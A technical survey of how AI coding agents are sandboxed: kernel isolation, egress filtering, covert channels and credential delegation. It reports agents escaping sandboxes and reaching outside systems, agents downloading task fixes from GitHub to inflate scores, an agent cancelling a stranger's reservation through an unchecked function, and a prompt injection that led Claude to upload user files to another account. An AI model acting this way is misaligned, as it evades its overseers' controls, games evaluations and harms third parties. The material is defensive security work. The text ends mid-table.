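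Under all these mechanisms, the program still makes system calls directly to the host's kernel. The developers of gVisor, an open-source sandbox, describe such a program as one system call away from compromising the host. They add that filters are hard to tighten because some programs need system calls that cover a wide range of operations. Wang and Zheng don't try to protect against kernel flaws and recommend a virtual machine when users who may attack each other share a computer.

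### Containers and gVisor

A container packages a program with the files it needs and runs it in its own namespaces, with limits on memory and processor time. The program still runs directly on the host's kernel, as *Profiling the Energy Consumption of Serverless Functions with Joule Profiler* (2026) explains. The container's practical advantage over a restricted process is that it starts with only its own files. The program can reach a host folder only if someone mounts it, as AgentBox does for MCP servers, so overlooked folders stay inaccessible.

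*Tracekit Box* (2026) describes the main weakness of containers, which is that a kernel bug affecting one affects all of them. Prasakis (2026), in *SideKernel*, also considers containers weaker than virtual machines, but finds Seatbelt harder to rank because its position depends on which attacks the user is worried about.

gVisor adds a second kernel between the program and the host. This kernel, called the Sentry, is itself an ordinary program that reimplements Linux's system calls in Go, a language that prevents many common memory errors. If a sandboxed program asks for its own process number, the Sentry answers from its own table without involving the host. Reading a mounted file does involve the host, so the Sentry makes its own system call from a short permitted list. It never passes on the program's original call. An attacker would therefore have to exploit both the Sentry and the host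 kernel, which share no code.

gVisor's reimplementation of Linux system calls is incomplete, so a program that needs a missing feature won't run properly. gVisor also slows some operations. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a healthcare deployment, reports 2 to 5 extra milliseconds for each new network connection and 20 to 40 per cent more overhead when reading files in sequence. The delay hardly mattered there because the model took 500 to 3,000 milliseconds to respond. It would probably matter more for a coding agent that compiles a large project.

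gVisor doesn't protect against side channels, in which a program infers secrets from how the hardware behaves. It also can't help if the software that launches containers has a flaw and starts one without gVisor.

### Virtual machines

A virtual machine has its own complete kernel. A program called a hypervisor isolates it from the host and gives it simulated devices, such as a disk and a network card. An attacker who takes over that kernel must still break through the hypervisor or one of those devices to reach the host. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* describes a dedicated virtual machine as the strongest separation available for the company's coding agent.

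The simulated devices are a common source of risk, so some hypervisors provide very few. Firecracker, which Amazon built for short cloud jobs, simulates network and disk devices but not USB or graphics. Engineers call such a machine a microVM. *Tracekit Box* runs every agent job in its own Firecracker microVM because it isolates the job strongly and starts quickly.

gVisor's *Security Model* disputes that virtual machines are automatically safer. It argues that the code simulating a device can be more complex than a simple system call, and that it often runs without a sandbox of its own. gVisor's developers have an interest in the comparison, but their argument also explains why Firecracker leaves devices out.

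*Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026) reports that, in 2026 tests, ordinary virtual machines were not enough to contain the models with the strongest cyber capabilities. Prasakis also cites a case in which an OpenAI agent escaped its sandbox and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. For models this capable, a virtual machine needs to be one of several barriers.

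### Start-up time and overhead

*Nanvix* (2026) compares several kinds of isolation on one server. One test started a small web server in a fresh sandbox and timed its first response, including network setup. Another measured how long a request took once the server was running.

| Isolation | Median time to first response | 99% of starts finished within | Median request once running |
|---|---|---|---|
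| Ordinary process | 3 ms | 19 ms | 0.12 ms |
| gVisor | 161 ms | 1,186 ms | 0.39 ms |
| Firecracker, started from scratch | 1,055 ms | 1,098 ms | 0.24 ms |
| Firecracker, restored from a snapshot | 69 ms | 84 ms | Not measured separately |

Restoring a snapshot, a saved copy of a machine's memory after it has started, removed most of the virtual machine's startup delay and made it start faster than gVisor. Wang and Zheng list a much lower startup time for Firecracker, about 100 milliseconds, probably because their figure excludes booting a full Linux system and setting up its network.

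Sandlock added about 5 milliseconds to a simple command on a laptop-class processor. Docker took roughly a quarter of a second to run the command, about 44 times Sandlock's total time. That difference matters for a coding agent that runs dozens of short commands a minute, if each command gets a new container. An agent that keeps one container open for the whole session waits only once for a container to start.

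Loading software often takes far longer than setting up the isolation boundary. In *Readie*, Sivaraman, Li and colleagues (2026) started a container with three large Python packages that were not already on the machine. The container took 17.4 seconds to become ready, including 15.0 seconds to download and unpack the layer that held the packages. When the packages were already on disk in compiled form, loading one took 1.00 to 2.80 seconds. Restoring a snapshot with the package already in memory took 0.29 to 0.42 seconds.

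Preparing the right snapshot is difficult because an agent decides what it needs as it works. In 30.8 per cent of 6,833 recorded sessions, the agent loaded new packages after its first step. Sivaraman and colleagues therefore keep a small set of snapshots and choose the one that should start each request soonest. For jobs with large packages, preparing snapshots well saves more time than switching to a weaker isolation boundary would.

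### Three designs at Anthropic

Anthropic uses three kinds of isolation because its products need different access and have different users. In the chat product claude.ai, Claude runs code in a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers, and the company discards the container after the session. The code can't reach the user's computer, so the sandbox mainly protects Anthropic's systems and isolates customers from one another. This setup limits the possible damage, but it also leaves Claude without a lasting workspace or access to the user's own files.

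Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, runs on the developer's machine because it would be of little use without the files there. Its sandbox uses Seatbelt or bubblewrap. Commands can read files and write inside the project folder, but they cannot connect to the network by default. If a command needs more access, the developer can approve an exception. Anthropic considers this reasonable because most developers can read shell commands and judge what they will do.

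Cowork is for general office work, and Anthropic didn't expect its users to evaluate shell commands. To set a fixed boundary that didn't depend on their judgement, Anthropic put the agent in a virtual machine on the user's computer. The virtual machine could access only the folder the user had selected and Claude's own settings folder. The user's credentials stayed outside it.

At first, Cowork's whole agent loop ran inside a virtual machine, and no process outside it could exempt a command from that isolation. Claude Code, by contrast, has an outer process that decides whether to sandbox each command, and a persuasive injected prompt or a tired user could lead that process to run a command without the sandbox. However, because Cowork's agent loop depended on the virtual machine, the entire product stopped working when the machine failed to start. Anthropic moved the loop onto the host and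 left code execution in the virtual machine, so that Claude could still respond and help fix the problem.

Anthropic says the move had little effect on security, because the virtual machine still restricts any code the agent runs. But it did add to the trusted computing base. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview* explains that the loop on the host also reads and writes files in connected folders and fetches web pages. The application's own permission checks limit those actions, so the virtual machine wouldn't contain a mistake in those checks. In July 2026, the news site Forkast reported a flaw that allowed escape from Cowork's local virtual machine.

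By October 2026, new Cowork sessions ran in the cloud by default, and the local design remained only for existing desktop installations. Each cloud session has a temporary sandbox on Anthropic's servers that contains both the agent loop and the code the agent writes. If the agent needs a file from the user's computer, it requests the file through the desktop app, which only opens folders the user has connected. This keeps agent-written code off the user's computer, but Anthropic's servers process any local file the agent opens. The local version didn't keep such files private either, since an agent has to send what it reads to the model.

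### File access and project settings

Cowork can mount a folder as read-only, read-write, or read-write without deletion. For the documentation agent, the developer could mount the source code read-only and put the README in a separate writable folder. Read-write without deletion suits someone who wants an agent to reorganise documents without losing any, though the agent can still replace everything inside a file.

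The software has to follow links before it checks whether a path is inside a mounted folder, or it could approve a file like the setup notes that led to the developer's private key. Links also affect rules that allow legitimate access. On macOS, the temporary folder `/tmp` is a link to `/private/tmp`, and Seatbelt checks the real location, so a rule that allows writing there has to name `/private/tmp`.

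Another weakness arose before Claude Code's sandbox could help. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of Claude Code acting on a project's settings before the user had agreed to trust the project. Anthropic fixed each one by making Claude Code wait for the user's agreement before reading or running anything from the folder. It advises other developers to treat opening a project with the same suspicion as a request from the internet.

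Even after the user has agreed to the settings, a sandboxed agent that can edit its own configuration files can add a command that runs outside the sandbox the next time the agent starts. Anthropic's sandbox runtime, a separate package that can enclose the whole of Claude Code, blocks writes to many of these files. On macOS it checks each write as it happens. On Linux it lists the files to protect at launch, so it doesn't protect those in repositories the agent creates later. Anthropic advises users to review such files after an unattended run.

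Anthropic reported that established components in the three designs, such as gVisor, seccomp and the hypervisors, had held up well, while the flaws were in software it had written around them. That is a good reason to use a standard sandbox instead of writing a custom one where the standard one will do. The later results that Schneier reported suggest that the standard components may not hold up as well against stronger models.

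### The sandbox in Codex

OpenAI's Codex has nearly the same design as Claude Code on a developer's machine. It uses Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap with seccomp on Linux. OpenAI's *Sandbox* describes three modes:

| Mode | What commands can do |
|---|---|
| Read-only | Read files, but need approval to run commands or make changes |
| Workspace-write, the usual default | Read files, write in the project folder and temporary folders, and run routine commands without network access |
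| Full access | Anything the user can do |

OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* says that Codex keeps its own settings and the repository's version history read-only, even within a writable project. Claude Code's sandbox, like Codex's, covers shell commands but not MCP servers. It also doesn't cover the built-in file tools, which have their own permission rules, or hooks, which are commands that run automatically at set moments. Anthropic therefore advises against relying on this sandbox alone when nobody is supervising the agent, and recommends a container, a virtual machine or its sandbox runtime.

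Both products allow broad read access by default. A command run to test the README could read the developer's private keys. The network block prevents the command from sending them out directly, but they could reach the model through the command's output or end up in the README. A cautious developer would also block reads outside the project. Anthropic considers both file and network limits necessary, since an agent with an open network can send out any file it can read, and one with unrestricted file access could alter the system to regain network access.

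OpenAI needed a different solution for Windows. Wiesen explains in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* that Microsoft's AppContainer suits apps whose access needs are known in advance, and a coding agent's are not. Windows Sandbox, a disposable virtual machine, lacks the developer's own files and tools and isn't available on Home editions. OpenAI's first version therefore restricted writes using Windows's file permissions. It could restrict network access only through settings that any program could ignore.

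The current version runs commands under one of two extra user accounts that Codex creates. The Windows firewall blocks all outgoing connections from one of these accounts, including those made by programs that ignore the settings. This is much stronger, but an administrator has to approve the installation.

The cloud version of Codex runs in containers that OpenAI manages and divides each job into two phases. During setup, the container can use the network and any secrets the user has configured, for example to download private packages. Codex then removes the secrets before the agent starts, and by default the agent works offline. Code that runs during setup has access to both the network and the secrets, so the user has to trust whatever the setup installs.

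Codex's Linux sandbox may not work inside a Docker container, because the container can block operations the sandbox needs. In that case, OpenAI advises users to set up the container to isolate Codex and to run Codex inside it with full access. It warns that a malicious project could then steal anything in the container, including Codex's credentials. OpenAI's configuration for its internal use of Codex permits only the read-only and workspace-write modes.

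In an informal survey by Prasakis, fewer than 40 per cent of 68 people who used coding agents ran them in a sandbox. The figure is only a rough indication, because he recruited respondents mostly through his own professional network, university and a local start-up community. Some may also have used a sandbox without knowing it, since Codex turns one on by default.

### What isolation hides from security software

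Many companies install endpoint detection software, which watches their computers for suspicious programs and files. When their security teams evaluated Cowork, they asked why this software couldn't monitor the agent's activity. Claude ran in a virtual machine that isolated it from the host, so security tools on the host could detect only a single hypervisor process.

Anthropic lets administrators retrieve logs of the agent's activity, but acknowledges that this isn't live monitoring. Moving Cowork to the cloud didn't solve this, because the agent's code no longer runs on the customer's computers. An organisation that has to monitor every program its staff run may therefore be unable to use the strongest isolation, or may need to negotiate an exception with its auditors.

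A restricted process is easier to monitor because it remains an ordinary process on the host. gVisor is in between. Its sandboxed processes don't appear in the host's process list, but gVisor's *The Sandbox Kernel for Agents* describes probes that report events inside the sandbox as they happen. The security team has to connect these reports to its existing tools, and an attacker who took over the Sentry could presumably falsify the reports.

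Network traffic is easier to observe from outside the sandbox. In Cowork's cloud sessions, all traffic has to pass through a proxy that code in the sandbox can't bypass or reconfigure.

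## Controlling network connections out of the sandbox

A sandboxed program that has read a private key can send it out most directly over the network. Blocking all egress, the traffic that leaves the sandbox, would close that route, but it would also stop the documentation agent from fetching the manual pages it needs and many coding tasks from downloading required packages. A filter therefore has to distinguish the connections a task needs from the rest, and how well it can do this depends on how much of each connection it can read.

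### What a filter can see

Suppose the agent fetches `https://docs.example.org/parser/install`. The request goes out in four steps:

| Step | What happens | What a filter can see without decrypting |
|---|---|---|
| Name lookup | The program asks a name server for the numerical address of docs.example.org | The host name, unless the program encrypts the lookup |
| Connection | The program connects to that address | The address and the port, a number that indicates the kind of service |
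| Encryption | The program and the website agree on keys, using a protocol called TLS | Usually the host name again, in the opening message |
| Request | The program asks for the page | Only the amount and timing of the traffic |

The request itself has a method, such as GET to fetch data or POST to send it. It also has a path that identifies the page, headers with details such as login tokens, and sometimes a body of data. TLS encrypts all of these, so a filter that doesn't decrypt the traffic can't reliably tell whether the agent is reading a page or uploading a file.

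The opening message contains the host name because one server may host many websites and needs to know which one the program wants. *TLS Encrypted Client Hello*, a standard from the IETF, the internet's main standards body, calls this name perhaps the most sensitive information that TLS leaves unencrypted, and gives programs a way to encrypt it. Encrypting the name protects people's privacy but prevents the filter from reading it. Rescorla (2025), the standard's first-named author, notes that the IP address can still reveal the destination, though many websites share one address. *Tracekit Box* refuses any connection that hides the name.

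Name lookups need a filter too. A lookup for an unfamiliar name normally reaches a server that the domain's owner controls, so a program that is allowed to look up any name can send out data in the names themselves. A safer design blocks lookups from inside the sandbox. The program instead passes the host name to a proxy, a server that makes connections on its behalf, which looks up the name only after finding it on the allowlist.

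### Closing the direct route

Programs usually get their proxy settings from environment variables, but nothing forces them to use those settings. According to Anthropic's guide to secure deployment, a standard web function in Node.js, a common system for running JavaScript, ignores these variables by default. The sandbox therefore has to block every route except the one through the proxy. Claude Code's sandbox does this on Linux by giving each command a network with no outside connection, and on macOS by using Seatbelt to block connections that don't go to the proxy.

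A program that ignores the proxy then can't connect, which also breaks some legitimate tools. Anthropic's sandbox documentation says that most database drivers can't connect, even to an approved host, and Docker's *Network policies* describes a similar proxy that blocks everything except web traffic. Vercel, a cloud company, wanted its sandbox to support databases, so its firewall reads the host name from the opening TLS message and lets other protocols through to approved hosts.

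Default settings can leave network access open without the developer noticing. If a required component is missing, Claude Code runs commands without the sandbox unless the developer has configured it to stop. Its domain list also doesn't apply to Claude's own tool for fetching web pages. According to OpenAI, turning on network access for commands in Codex gives them unrestricted access unless the developer also turns on the proxy.

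In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) guarded against such mistakes while benchmarking coding agents under strict security rules. Before every run, they tested each restriction and cancelled the run if one was inactive. Any organisation could copy this check with little effort.

### Filtering by address and by host name

Filtering by address has the same weaknesses as AgentBox's firewall because websites share addresses and sometimes change them. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a design for running agents on Kubernetes (software that manages containers across many machines), therefore calls for rules that can match host names. The design first blocks all traffic in both directions, then lets the agent reach only the name service, an internal gateway and a short list of outside hosts, typically just the model's provider. Data can still leave through name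 lookups if the name service answers for any name on the internet.

The order of the rules matters when a list has exceptions. The firewall described in GitHub's *Security Architecture* checks blocked names, then approved names, and refuses everything else. An administrator can therefore approve every host under `example.com` but block `internal.example.com`. Notation can also change what a rule covers. In Codex, `*.example.com` covers `api.example.com` but not `example.com`.

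A host-name filter relies on a name that the program supplies, and the program can supply a false one. Claude Code's proxy allows or blocks a connection based on the name in the connection request and doesn't normally inspect the encrypted traffic, so Anthropic warns that code in the sandbox may be able to reach hosts that aren't on the allowlist. *Tracekit Box* also requires the name in the opening TLS message to match the one in the connection request, but only a proxy that decrypts the traffic can check the name inside the encrypted request.

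An approved domain name can also lead to an unsafe address, because the domain's owner decides which address a lookup returns. The lookup could return an address on the developer's machine, or the internal address from which cloud machines collect their credentials. Claude Code's proxy refuses names that resolve only to such local addresses, but allows approved names that resolve to an organisation's private network. Codex blocks both kinds of address by default.

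OpenAI describes the Codex check as best-effort because a name could resolve to a different address between the check and the connection. The same gap lets another program swap a file after a monitor has approved it. *Tracekit Box* looks up each name only once, outside the sandbox, so an attacker can't exploit a second lookup that returns a different address.

### Decrypting the traffic

A proxy has to decrypt a request to filter it by method, path or content. The operator installs a certificate in the sandbox that makes programs accept the proxy as if it were the website. The program encrypts its request to the proxy, which decrypts it, checks it and sends it to the real site over a separate encrypted connection. Anyone who took over the proxy could read every password and document passing through it, so the proxy becomes an important part of the trusted computing base. Anthropic warns that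 managing the certificates adds complexity.

The simplest rule at this level limits which HTTP methods an agent can use. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* describes a setting that lets users of Codex's cloud version allow only GET, HEAD and OPTIONS, which are meant for retrieving information, and block methods such as POST that send it. This stops ordinary uploads, though a GET request can still carry data in its web address.

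*Avalon-M1* (2026), which describes training a model to work in teams of agents, goes further by giving each sandbox an ordered list of rules that can match a request's host, path and method. If none of these match, the proxy applies ready-made rules for common package registries (public services that distribute software libraries), then refuses anything still unmatched. A refused request returns an error with the reason, so the tool fails at once instead of waiting for a reply. The proxy can also run in a trial mode that records what it would have blocked, which helps because finding the right domains may take some trial and error, as OpenAI says.

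*Aegis OS* (2026), a system for running several coding agents on one machine, also scans the content of requests. It would block a private key pasted into a GitHub comment, even if the agent had permission to post comments. It resolves each web path before checking it, just as a monitor should resolve file paths before checking them.

Scanners of this kind look for text that resembles a known secret. *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (2026) points out that these scanners miss a key hidden in a document's spacing, because the visible text contains no secret. It proposes supplementing them with a monitor that looks for hidden data in text and audio. An attacker who controls the agent can choose the encoding, so scanning is more useful against accidental leaks than deliberate ones.

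### The documentation agent's allowlist

The agent needs only the pages of one library's manual. Each kind of filter can express that limit with a different precision:

| What the filter checks | The rule | What could still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Address | The documentation site's address | Any data, to any website at that address |
| Host name | docs.example.org | Any data, through any form, comment box or upload page on the site |
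| Host name and method | GET requests to docs.example.org | Data written into the web address or the headers |
| Host name, method and path | GET requests for pages under `/parser/` | Data in headers or after the page's path, unless the proxy removes it |
| Full request | The same pages, with nothing added to the address and only standard headers | The choice, order and timing of the pages |

The stricter rules also reduce how many people could receive the data. Under an address rule, an attacker might only have to rent a website from the same hosting company, while under the full-request rule he would need access to the documentation site's traffic or logs.

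Even that last channel can carry a secret. If the agent may request any of *N* pages, its choice of page conveys up to

> log₂ *N* bits per request

If an agent can request any page of a 256-page manual, its choice of page can leak 8 bits, or one byte, per request. It could leak a 32-byte key in 32 requests, which wouldn't be an unusual number for an agent reading a manual. Limiting the number of requests would slow the leak, and downloading the whole manual before the agent starts would stop it.

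None of these rules prevents the manual itself from containing a prompt injection. They limit where a hijacked agent could send what it knows.

### Every function at an approved address

In its account of how it contains Claude, Anthropic describes a failure that occurred even though the filter applied its rule correctly. The Cowork agent has to contact Anthropic's service at `api.anthropic.com`, so that address was on its allowlist. The service handles requests to the model, but it also stores uploaded files for any customer with a valid key.

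An outside researcher reported that a malicious file in the user's folder could get Claude, running in Cowork, to upload the user's other files to somebody else's Anthropic account. The proxy let the files through because the destination was on its list of allowed hosts. The virtual machine was not at fault, and a stricter list wouldn't have helped, because Cowork can't function without access to that host.

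Anthropic now considers each allowlist entry permission to use every function at that address, including functions unrelated to why it was approved. Allowing `api.anthropic.com`, for example, also allowed file uploads to any account. Anthropic had previously thought of the allowlist as a filter on destinations.

The fix was a second proxy, inside the virtual machine, that decrypts traffic to Anthropic's service. It accepts only requests that carry the token issued to that session, so a request with anyone else's key fails. It also blocks headers that would make Anthropic's servers fetch something from another site. Anthropic couldn't run the token check on its own servers, because a request from Cowork looks the same there as one from any other customer's program. Because the proxy runs inside the virtual machine, code that took over the machine's operating system could presumably interfere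 with it.

Anthropic had written the failed proxy itself, but commercial filters can have flaws too. *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026) reported in October that researchers had found a flaw in Vercel Sandbox's network filter that could let agents send data outside the approved networks.

Network rules grant the most access when they allow broad sites. Docker's *Policies* warns that allowing `github.com` permits access to anything on it, including content that users have uploaded. OpenAI's ready-made list for Codex contains about 70 domains for downloading software, including `github.com` and `google.com`. The list is convenient for installing packages, but a developer who chooses it to install one library also gives the agent access to many sites where strangers can publish instructions and, if uploads are allowed, receive data.

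*Avalon-M1* measured how agents use network access when nobody is attacking them. Its training tasks included real bugs from public code repositories, whose fixes are on GitHub. The sandbox needed network access to download repositories and install software. After the developers removed the fixes from the sandbox, agents in 24 of 66 sessions from one set of tasks used that access to download the repository or the fix from GitHub. Those sessions scored 0.58 on average, compared with 0.05 for the others.

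Blocking GitHub alone would not have solved this, because the public package registry for the Go language supplies any later version of a repository, including the one with the fix. The developers therefore put rules blocking the task's repository, and copies of it under other names, before the rule allowing the registry. Those rules depend on the task, so a fixed list of safe sites could not have replaced them.

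### Package mirrors and caches

An organisation can often give agents the outside material they need without connecting them to the original sources. A package mirror is an internal server that supplies copies of packages from public registries, and a web cache does the same for web pages. The agent contacts only the internal server, where the organisation can control what comes in and record who asked for it.

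The protection this gives depends on when the server fetches its copies. If it already holds everything, a request from the sandbox causes no outside traffic, and the documentation site's operator can't see which pages the agent read. If it fetches missing items on demand, the request still reaches the outside world through the server. The server is then a deputy in Hardy's sense, because it has internet access the agent lacks and uses it at the agent's request.

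By default, Codex's web search returns results from a cached index that OpenAI maintains instead of fetching live pages. OpenAI says this reduces exposure to prompt injection, because an attacker can't show the agent a page written moments earlier, but it still advises users to treat the results as untrusted. A malicious page already in the index would still be dangerous, and a package mirror can likewise hold a malicious package.

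Some work needs open network access only at the start, as in Codex's two-phase cloud version. The sandboxes in *Avalon-M1* also switch to stricter network rules after setup. Before the agent runs its first command, the proxy closes every connection opened under the old rules, including those still waiting for a reply. Otherwise, a program started during setup could keep a connection open and send data through it after the stricter rules took effect.

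The developer could do the same for her documentation agent by saving the manual in a read-only folder and installing the test packages in advance. The sandbox would then need no outside connection, except to the model's provider if the agent loop runs inside it. But she would have to predict what the agent will need, and a saved manual can be out of date.

### OpenAI's research network before and after July 2026

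OpenAI used mirrors and a cache in the environment where it trains and evaluates models, and its technical report on the incident that followed describes the design. Each run had its own container with tools such as a shell, Python and a browser, and OpenAI controlled the container's network access separately. Some runs were meant to have no internet access, while others needed to install packages or read web pages.

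Containers got packages from internal mirrors, including one running Artifactory, a commercial package server, so they never had to contact a public registry directly. Runs that needed web pages could use a cache with centrally enforced rules. The design was meant to prevent uncontrolled connections, block prohibited destinations and show which model generated which traffic. This arrangement was careful by the standards of most systems described so far.

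In July 2026, agents being evaluated got past the package service and reached systems outside OpenAI. Their containers had no direct internet access, but they could reach a shared service that did. OpenAI concluded that blocking direct access isn't enough when other services, cloud infrastructure or private network links can lead outside.

It responded by restricting research systems to a tightly controlled set of destinations and by limiting these indirect paths. Runs that are high-risk or use untrusted code may no longer access the internet, directly or through another service, except through a cached service for specific work that needs it. Other runs may use that service, including to fetch live pages, only case by case. High-risk code must also run in virtual machines.

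Two layers now restrict network access for these runs, one at the sandbox and one across the wider group of machines. Neither the code in a sandbox nor a compromised service should be able to change its own limits. *Avalon-M1* uses a similar pair, with rules in the proxy and in the Kubernetes network settings, both outside the sandbox.

A second layer helps most when it fails for different reasons from the first. If each layer missed one attack in a hundred, and the failures were unrelated, both would miss one in ten thousand. But if both layers allow traffic to the same package server, an attacker who takes over that server gets past both. OpenAI is therefore also isolating, restricting or replacing the services that sandboxes can still reach.

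These changes address the route the agents took. But some research tasks need live web access, and an agent that can't finish its task may start probing for another way out. OpenAI was still making some of the changes when it published the report, which doesn't include tests of how well the new network resists attack.

### Shared services as channels between agents

Two sandboxes with no connection to each other can still communicate if both can use the same service. Suppose the developer also runs a support agent that answers questions from the public. The documentation agent can read her private code but has no internet access, while the support agent has internet access but can't read the code. If both can write to the same package mirror, a hijacked documentation agent could upload the code as a package, and a hijacked support agent could download it and send it out, without either agent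 exceeding its own limits.

This leak fits one of Lampson's classes because the mirror is storage that another program can read. Making the mirror read-only for agents closes that channel but may leave a weaker one. A cache usually returns an item faster if somebody has requested it before, so one agent can signal to another by choosing which items to request. A separate cache for each run would prevent this, following Saltzer and Schroeder's advice to share as few mechanisms as possible, but the same packages would be downloaded many times.

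Ordinary office tools can also connect agents. After the exercise in which a disguised prompt got Claude to send out a colleague's credentials, Anthropic's staff posted the prompt in their internal Slack to discuss it. Someone pointed out that some of the company's agents read Slack, so the team added a distinctive marker to the thread so they would notice if an agent picked up the text.

In *Aegis OS* on Linux, the connection points for other agents' filtering proxies are visible inside each sandbox. Each proxy applies its own agent's rules, so without a further check, an agent with a short allowlist could send its traffic through the proxy of an agent with a longer one. *Aegis OS* therefore gives each sandbox a random token and refuses any connection that doesn't include the right one.

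## Credentials, delegation and revocation

A network filter can let an agent reach a service, but the service still has to decide what the agent may do there, usually by checking a credential. If the user gives the agent her password or a permanent key, the service can't distinguish the agent from her. The agent can then do anything she can do with the account, and so can anyone who tricks it into revealing the credential.

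OAuth, the protocol whose scopes MiniScope chooses between, replaces the password with an access token. The token is a string that the service accepts as proof that the user agreed to certain access. It covers particular scopes, such as `files:read`, and usually expires. Most services accept a token from anyone who presents it, so a thief can use a stolen one until it expires or the service cancels it.

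### How an MCP server recognises an agent

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) applies OAuth to remote MCP servers. Besides the client and the MCP server, it involves an authorization server, which logs the user in and issues tokens. Suppose the documentation agent needs files that the developer keeps on a hosted MCP server. The first connection works like this:

1. The client sends a request without a token. The MCP server refuses it and replies with the location of its authorization server and, ideally, the scope that the request needs, such as `files:read`.
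2. The client identifies itself to the authorization server, preferably with the web address of a document that describes it.
3. The client opens the developer's browser at the authorization server. The request names the MCP server that the token is for and includes a hash of a random secret that the client has just generated.
4. The developer logs in and approves the access. Her browser carries a one-time code back to the client.
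5. The client exchanges the code and the secret for an access token. Somebody who had intercepted the code would not have the secret.
6. The client attaches the token to every request it sends to the MCP server, so the model never has to see it.

Each token is valid for one MCP server. A server must reject tokens issued for other servers, and it must not forward a client's token to another service. Otherwise, a malicious weather server could use the token it received to read the developer's files on another server.

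If the agent later tries to write a file, the server replies that the token lacks `files:write`. The client can then ask the developer to approve a new token with the old scopes plus `files:write`. Keeping the old scopes avoids repeated requests for the same access, but the agent's authority grows during the session and the procedure has no step that reduces it.

The July 2026 version of MCP mostly tightened existing rules. *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) explains that a client must now check which authorization server sent a reply whenever the reply names one, and that it can't reuse one authorization server's credentials at another. Tabata notes that these concerns have been familiar in OAuth systems for many years.

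None of this covers local servers, which should take their credentials from environment variables instead. For remote servers, the protocol makes authorization optional.

### What real servers check

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, measured how many operators use it. (They are a different team from the Zhou and Zhang who wrote the access-control survey.) They collected 28,715 candidate addresses from two search engines for internet-connected machines, sent each an MCP greeting, and found 7,973 live servers.

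| Authentication | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |
| Fixed token or key | 2,312 | 29.00% |

Most of the sampled open servers were tests or demonstrations that didn't appear to hold sensitive data, so the first row overstates the immediate danger. But one was a company's internal customer database, and anyone who connected could query more than 5,000 records with names, phone numbers and addresses.

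The team then tested 119 of the OAuth servers and found 325 flaws, with at least one in every server. On 114 servers, anyone could register a program and choose where the login codes would go. On 81, the authorization server didn't properly enforce the random secret that stops someone from using an intercepted code. On 72, the consent page didn't show the user where the code was going.

Those 119 servers aren't representative of all 2,428, because Zhou and colleagues tested only servers that let programs register automatically, which is where the most common flaw arises. They also had to leave out 316 servers with strict enterprise access controls, which were probably better protected. The July 2026 specification discourages automatic registration and keeps it only for older authorization servers.

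*Exposed by Design* (2026) reports similar results from another sample, in which 380 of 414 audited servers lacked OAuth. Some used fixed tokens instead, but these were often predictable or empty. Across 640 servers, the audit also found 687 tools that could run shell commands without authentication.

### Whose reservation?

Even when an agent logs in correctly, a security gap remains if its token only controls which functions it can call. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI, 2026), an industry group, describes a case from August 2026 in which a consumer agent running on Claude was booking a gym class for its user and cancelled a stranger's reservation without being asked. The agent had legitimate access to the gym's booking service. It had found that the service didn't check whose reservation it was cancelling, and it tried the function on the first person on the waiting list.

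No sandbox would have prevented this, because the agent needed the booking service for its task. A scope such as `bookings:cancel` wouldn't have helped either, since it would have authorised the call without specifying a booking. The service needed a further condition:

```
allow cancel(booking) when booking.owner == token.user
```

The gym's programmers should have included this check for human customers too. Few customers would have looked for the gap, but an agent trying to get its user into a full class may test every function it can reach.

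The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) wants a credential to specify whose resource the agent may act on and up to what limit, so that the service can check both on every call. If a credential permits sending mail without naming a recipient, the service can't check whether the agent is allowed to write to that person.

### Brokers, short-lived tokens and macaroons

Suppose the developer also wants the agent to publish the README on a code-hosting site, using her account. She could keep her credential in a broker, a separate program that performs approved operations for the agent. Zhou and Zhang describe one such system, SUDP. The agent submits a standard-form description of an operation, such as replacing one repository's README with a given text, and the developer approves it. The broker checks that the operation matches the approval, attaches the credential, sends the request and returns only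 the result to the agent.

A hijacked agent then has no key to leak, but it can still ask the broker to use the key. The broker is a deputy in Hardy's sense, and if it attached the credential to any request for that site, the agent would in effect control the whole account. The broker is also part of the trusted computing base, and an attacker who broke into it could take every credential it holds.

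Short-lived tokens limit what an agent can access and for how long. At the start of a task, an issuer verifies which agent is requesting the token and for whom, selects the scopes, sets an expiry time and signs the token. The service checks the signature, scopes and expiry on every request. When the task ends, the issuer cancels the token or lets it expire. The token that Anthropic ties to each Cowork session limits access in a similar way. CoSAI recommends a new credential for each task, and reports that a fixed database password and a reusable network key worsened the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face.

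Access tokens that expire quickly can interrupt long tasks. Clients can avoid this with a refresh token, which they exchange for new access tokens without asking the user again. But a refresh token is itself a long-lived secret, so it has to be kept where the agent can't access it. Choosing the right scopes is also hard. Some of the systems that Zhou and Zhang survey match the task's description to the available scopes by meaning, and a poor match could give the agent too much access for as long as the token lasts.

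A macaroon is a token whose holder can add restrictions but never remove them. It relies on a keyed hash, written *H* here, which turns a key and a text into a short value that nobody can work backwards from. The service has a secret key *K*. It issues a token with the value s₀, and each later holder can add a restriction by computing the next value:

> s₀ = H(K, the token's name)
>
> s₁ = H(s₀, "only the parser repository")
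>
> s₂ = H(s₁, "only until 15:00")

The agent receives the token's name, both restrictions in readable form, and s₂. To remove the time limit, it would need s₁, which it can't calculate from s₂. But it can add a third restriction, such as "only the README", without contacting the service. It computes H(s₂, "only the README") and gives the result to a sub-agent. When the sub-agent uses the token, the service recomputes the whole chain from *K*. It refuses the request if the final value differs from the token's, if the request breaks any restriction, or if it can't interpret a restriction.

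Macaroons don't require holders to narrow a token before passing it on, so a hijacked agent can pass on its own token unchanged. They also can't correct an initial token that was too broad. CAPMAS, another system in Zhou and Zhang's survey, combines macaroons with scopes matched to the task, so its protection depends on how well those scopes fit the task.

| Design | What the agent has | What a hijacked agent can do | How to withdraw access |
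|---|---|---|---|
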